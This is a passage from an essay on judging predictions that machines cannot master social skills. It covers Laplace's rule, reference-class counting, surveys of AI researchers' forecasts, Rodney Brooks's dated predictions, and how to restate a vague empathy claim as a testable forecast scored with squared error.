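People's beliefs about a machine's inner state can also matter. If borrowers feel less bound by a promise made to a machine, the machine will recover less money even if it says the right words.

Finally, people treat strong demand for a skill as evidence that machines lack it. Deming's finding that social skills paid off better in the 2000s than in the 1980s is easy to misuse in this way. If a town's only interpreter doubles her fees the year before a good translation program arrives, her fees show that customers had no substitute that year. They don't show how close the program was to completion, and its engineers may already have half finished it. Falling pay would be just as ambiguous, since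 it could mean that a machine had taken the work or that more interpreters had moved to town.

### Will the next claim fail too?

A few well-publicised predictions about what machines cannot do have failed. Whether those failures justify dismissing every new prediction of this kind depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to judge a new one, and on how many of those cases are really separate.

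The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple rule for estimates like this. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule adds one imaginary case of each kind to the record, so someone with no cases starts at 50%, and someone with a short record never reaches 0% or 100%.

As a hypothetical example, suppose ten claims about the limits of machines have been judged and eight have failed. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next claim will fail is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 75%.

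If all eight failed because of language models, they count as one event, just as an insurer would treat eight houses flooded on the same night as evidence of one storm. If the two surviving claims also share a cause, such as the need for a body, they count as a second event, and the rule gives (1 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 50%. If the two survived for unrelated reasons, there is one failure in three events, and the rule gives (1 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 40%.

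Memory distorts the count too. A forecast that machines would never do something makes a good story once they do it, but hardly anyone writes about a forecast that held. If the invented record is missing ten forecasts that held, the full count is eight failures out of 20, and the estimate falls from 75% to (8 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 41%.

Even a careful review of predictions can be skewed by the choice of forecaster. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu chose Zitron because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. Bold claims attract citations and are perhaps also more likely to be wrong, so Zitron's record may not be typical of sceptics. In 2022, Luu had reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and found that they were generally wrong too.

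"The next claim will fail" also needs a date. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of failing in any given year, again an invented figure. The chance that it fails within three years is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27%, and within twenty years it is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. So a person can consistently expect most claims containing "never" to fail eventually and most claims about the next three years to hold.

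So the same invented record can support anything from 40% to 75%, depending on how one counts. Rather than choosing among these figures by taste, it is better to ask whether the cause of the earlier failures applies to the new case. Language models overturned claims that machines could not master written conversation because people had left behind so much of it to learn from. That is a good reason to doubt a new claim that machines will never negotiate well by email, but it gives little reason to doubt that a nurse will still be better than any machine at calming a frightened toddler before an injection.

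Luu relies on a more modest rule, that people who call something impossible while it is already happening are probably wrong. By that rule, the World Economic Forum's 2025 statement that empathy showed no substitution potential was probably wrong. The rule does not help in judging claims about things that have not happened yet.

### Other records of AI forecasting

Forecasts of AI in general have also failed, often by being too optimistic. Armstrong and Sotala worked with a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. They could derive a date for human-level AI from 95 of these, 62 made by experts and 33 by non-experts. Among the experts, 34% put the date 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

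Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not detectably improve these predicted dates. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years must wait twenty years to find out. A salesman learns within minutes whether he has made a sale, which may make him very good at selling but gives him no practice at predicting what machines will sell.

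The fifteen failures can't show that optimists are worse forecasters than pessimists, because by 2012 only predictions that human-level AI would arrive early could have failed. Someone who expected it in 2090 might have been just as wrong, but nobody could have known yet. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's, and found that experts were overconfident in general.

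*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey, answered by 352 AI researchers, that included some socially demanding jobs. Together the researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people in retail work by 2031, in writing a bestseller by 2049 and in surgery by 2053. They therefore saw the need for social skills as a much smaller obstacle to automation than the economists did, at least in retail. They also disagreed a great deal with one another. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it to be feasible to automate retail sales in ten years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take twenty.

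The survey also asked when machines would be able to serve telephone banking customers as well as human operators do, including with unusual requests, "without annoying customers more than humans". The 31 researchers who answered gave machines an even chance of doing this within 8.2 years, or by about 2024. The voice agent that interviewed job applicants in the Philippines suggests that this forecast was close, but interviewing is a different task, and customers who have lost a bank card may be harder to satisfy than job applicants.

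In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was to name an existing occupation likely to be among the last that machines could fully take over.

| Occupational group | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
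| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

The group containing counsellors, social workers and clergy did not make the top five. The researchers weren't dismissing social skills, since nurses and managers need them too. But the researchers' most common answer was work like their own, perhaps because people notice the difficulties of the job they know best. Kai-Fu Lee and the economists may likewise have underrated the difficulty of jobs they did not do.

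Grace and colleagues tried to separate skill from preference and employment. They told respondents to ignore any task where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents still gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to justify. One explanation the researchers suggest is that people asked about occupations thought about adoption anyway.

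Smaller changes in wording also changed the forecasts. Researchers asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put human-level performance at every task 17 years away, while those asked to estimate the chance for given years put it 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

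The newest record suggests the opposite of the oldest one. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public expected much too little, as did superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events). AI researchers did somewhat better but also expected too little. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

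Todd was more bullish than most of the others, but still expected AI to reach only 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

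This shows that a forecast of slow progress is not necessarily a safe one. The implications for social skills are less clear, because Todd scored mathematics, coding, revenue and the use of AI at work. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn at once which answers were right, but nobody can check a letter to a bereaved friend that way. Persuasion is somewhere in between, since researchers can measure how far each conversation moved the listener and have already trained models on the results. If quick, reliable feedback drives progress, models should improve faster at persuading people than at comforting them.

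Todd's forecasters also all misjudged the same 18 months. Their errors on mathematics and revenue probably have a common cause, which is that AI kept to the faster trend that began in 2024, so in a record like Laplace's they should count as fewer independent errors than they seem. Most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment by now. Similarly, the sceptics' claims about jobs have held up longer than some of their claims about social skills.

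A verdict on a forecast can look different within months. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, set out an unusually aggressive scenario for AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reporting in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had not expected for another five months. The two measures differ, so the later estimate does not simply reverse the earlier one, but it gave readers who had dismissed the scenario in February reason to reconsider.

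### Predictions with dates on them

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, has made his predictions unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh review. The eighth, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he had missed.

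Brooks lists his predictions with their original dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Several concern social abilities or care. Each prediction has one or more labels. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050.

| What Brooks predicted | Date |
|---|---|
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not easily fall into recognisable patterns | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023; in use in 2025 |
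| A robot that gives the elderly several kinds of physical help, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people as a six-year-old understands them | Not before 2050 |

Brooks's labels show what would prove him wrong. A "no earlier than 2028" prediction fails only if the event happens before 2028. It is correct even if the event never happens, so a forecaster could build a good record by choosing safe early years. Adding a "by" date removes this advantage. Brooks did this for dexterous robot hands, which he expected to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040.

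In July 2026 he scored the prediction about robots physically helping the elderly, 18 months early. He had seen no reliable demonstration of a robot doing even one of the tasks, so he thought it safe to say that none would be doing several by 2028. If he is right, machines have made much less progress on the physical side of caring than on the written side. He takes no pleasure in this, because he expects a severe shortage of people to do the work.

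His wording still leaves room for argument. ChatGPT appeared a month before 2023 and was very widely used long before 2025. Whether it met the prediction about conversation depends on how much context counts as "long-term" and how soon a pattern must be "easily" recognisable. The prediction about a six-year-old is even harder to judge. GPT-4 solved Kosinski's false-belief tasks about as well as children of that age, so one reader might say that a machine met the prediction in 2023, 27 years early. Another could reply that answering questions about characters in a story is not having a "real idea" of anyone, and that GPT-4 is not a robot. "Real idea" could refer to a skill or to something machines lack in principle, and putting a date on the prediction doesn't settle which.

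Brooks describes himself as "hemming and hawing" when something resembles what he said would take longer but differs from what everyone had been promising. His example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which remote staff can instruct when the cars get into difficulty. He has a point, because in 2018 people were promising cars that needed no such help. But any forecaster who judges his own predictions can find a difference like this when he needs one. For his forecast about driverless taxis in 50 American cities, Brooks avoided the problem by counting taxis with remote help, a looser definition that worked against him. Kapor and Kurzweil had a better solution, which was to leave the decision to a committee.

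A forecast date is also of little use unless it is clear which stage it refers to. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks separates the time it takes to get an idea working in the laboratory, to generate hype about it, to deploy it widely and to reshape the economy. He thinks that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread and that reshaping an economy takes more than 50. People took up chatbots far faster, but they could do so without reorganising a business. A hospital that wants to replace its counsellors has to change contracts, insurance and staff, so his figures may be more accurate for claims that AI will replace workers than for the use of AI at home.

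### Rewriting a vague claim

In 2025, MIT Sloan included empathy among the "uniquely human capabilities that AI cannot recreate". No result could settle that as it stands. Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for the most reasonable testable version of such a claim, without weakening it to protect its author or stretching it to make it easy to refute. One version would be:

*By 31 December 2030, no AI system will match licensed therapists at reducing symptoms in adults with moderate depression, over twelve weekly sessions by video call, when the patients know whether they are talking to a person or a machine.*

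The task is reducing symptoms, the comparison group is licensed therapists, and the setting is treatment by video. A few details remain:

- **The test**: a preregistered randomised trial with at least 200 patients in each group.
- **What "match" means**: on a 27-point depression questionnaire, the trial rules out an average result more than 2 points worse than the therapists'.
- **If nobody runs such a trial**: the verdict is "untested", and the forecaster gets no credit.

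Several claims about social skills have held only because nobody has tested them, which is why the last rule matters. The 2-point margin is a judgement, so a sceptic and an enthusiast should agree on it before the trial starts.

The forecaster should also give a probability. A common way to score it is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it fails. Someone who gives the claim a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.09, if it holds and 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or 0.49, if it fails. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One score proves very little, but twenty, on different skills, would begin to show whether a person knows something about the subject.

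Loaiza and Rigobon, whose framework MIT Sloan was describing, might fairly object that reducing symptoms is not the same as empathy. But if only people can share an emotion, and sharing it helps, patients should do worse with a machine. If Loaiza and Rigobon don't expect that, they are making a claim about what machines can do in principle, and a student choosing a career or a hospital planning its staff should not treat it as a forecast. A forecast about therapists' jobs would have to be stated separately and include a number of therapists, because a machine could pass this trial in 2030 without any therapist losing their job.
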